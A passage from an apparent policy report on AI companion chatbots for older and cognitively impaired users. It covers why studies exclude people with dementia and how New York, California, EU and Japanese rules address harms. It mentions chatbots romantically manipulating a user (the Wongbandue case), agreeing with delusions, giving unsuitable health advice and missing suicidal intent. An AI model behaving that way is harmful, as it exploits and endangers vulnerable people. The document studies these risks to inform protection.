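Consent forms and warnings do little for people who cannot understand them. One woman in the study by Meng and colleagues stopped when she got a warning to contact her family, although she "didn't fully understand". Too much protection is also harmful. A 60-year-old man with mild impairment could not change the time of his reminder without a relative's face scan.

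### Why evidence is thinnest for those most at risk

Researchers usually leave the people most likely to be harmed out of their studies. AIST excluded people with dementia from the national trial, the Seoul interviews covered users who seldom missed a call, and the Hyodol study chose people who could talk to the doll without help. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, a 2026 study on a rare disease of the nervous system, excluded anyone whose dementia, aphasia or deafness would prevent a conversation. It also had a coordinator in the room, and clinicians checked every answer before the patient saw it. These precautions are right in a trial, but they remove the dangers that someone alone at night would face.

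Researchers have understandable reasons for leaving out people with severe impairment. Valid consent takes longer to obtain, loneliness questionnaires require people to remember the past week, and ethics committees are cautious. Meng and colleagues set out to include people with severe impairment, but all 11 in that group took part only through a carer. The study's 14 carers, half of them doctors, could describe what a person did with the system, but not whether she felt deceived or frightened.

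People with dementia are also unlikely to report harm. Someone who takes bad advice or tells a stranger her bank details may not remember the conversation that led to it. Wongbandue's family found his messages only the day after he fell.

The trials of Paro show that this gap in evidence is avoidable. Researchers enrolled hundreds of people with dementia and had observers rate their agitation and mood. Trials of AI companions could do the same, and could also have independent reviewers check the transcripts for false advice and agreement with delusions.

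### Laws and guidance in December 2026

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal talk. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a suicide procedure too, and a clear notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It requires regular reminders only for minors, and it allows users who suffer harm to sue.

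Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Since February 2025, it has also banned AI that exploits someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. EU data protection law covers what people say about their health.

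Japan relies mostly on general rules. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no fines. Official guidance for medical and care providers covers how to handle personal information and supervise contractors, and in 2023 the privacy regulator warned organisations about entering personal data into generative AI services. The only rule here that directly protects human contact is the condition that private care residences with the lower staffing ratio keep visiting residents who need it. None of this guidance applies to family members who install an app on an older relative's phone.

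| Harm | New York and California companion laws | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less human contact | No | No | Only where a residence runs with fewer staff |
| Loss of a companion when a service closes | No | No | No |
| Unsuitable health advice | No | Rarely | No specific rule |
| Agreement with delusions | Only if the user talks of suicide | Possibly, under the ban on exploitation | No specific rule |
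| Romantic manipulation | Partly, through disclosure | Yes, if a regulator can prove exploitation | No specific rule |
| Misuse of stored conversations | Not under these laws | Yes, under data protection law | Partly, through privacy law and guidance |

Disclosure rules would probably not have saved Wongbandue. His chat already began with a notice and, at a thousand words, might have been too short to trigger a reminder required every three hours. ElliQ's active users talk to it for about 23 minutes a day, so they would not hear a reminder either. The European ban fits his case better, but a regulator would apply it after the harm. The suicide procedures may help more, though a law can require a procedure without ensuring that the model recognises when to use it. In one GrandGuard example, the model would have to recognise the risk when a user says that life feels meaningless and asks for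 the highest tower nearby.

Warning a trusted relative might have worked, because his family spent the whole day trying to keep him at home without knowing that his friend was a chatbot. Some of the systems that Meng and colleagues studied already involve relatives this way, but none of these laws requires it. Almost all the participants with mild impairment felt some tension between this protection and their independence, so the person would need to choose, while still able to, which relative to involve and what kinds of messages to pass on.
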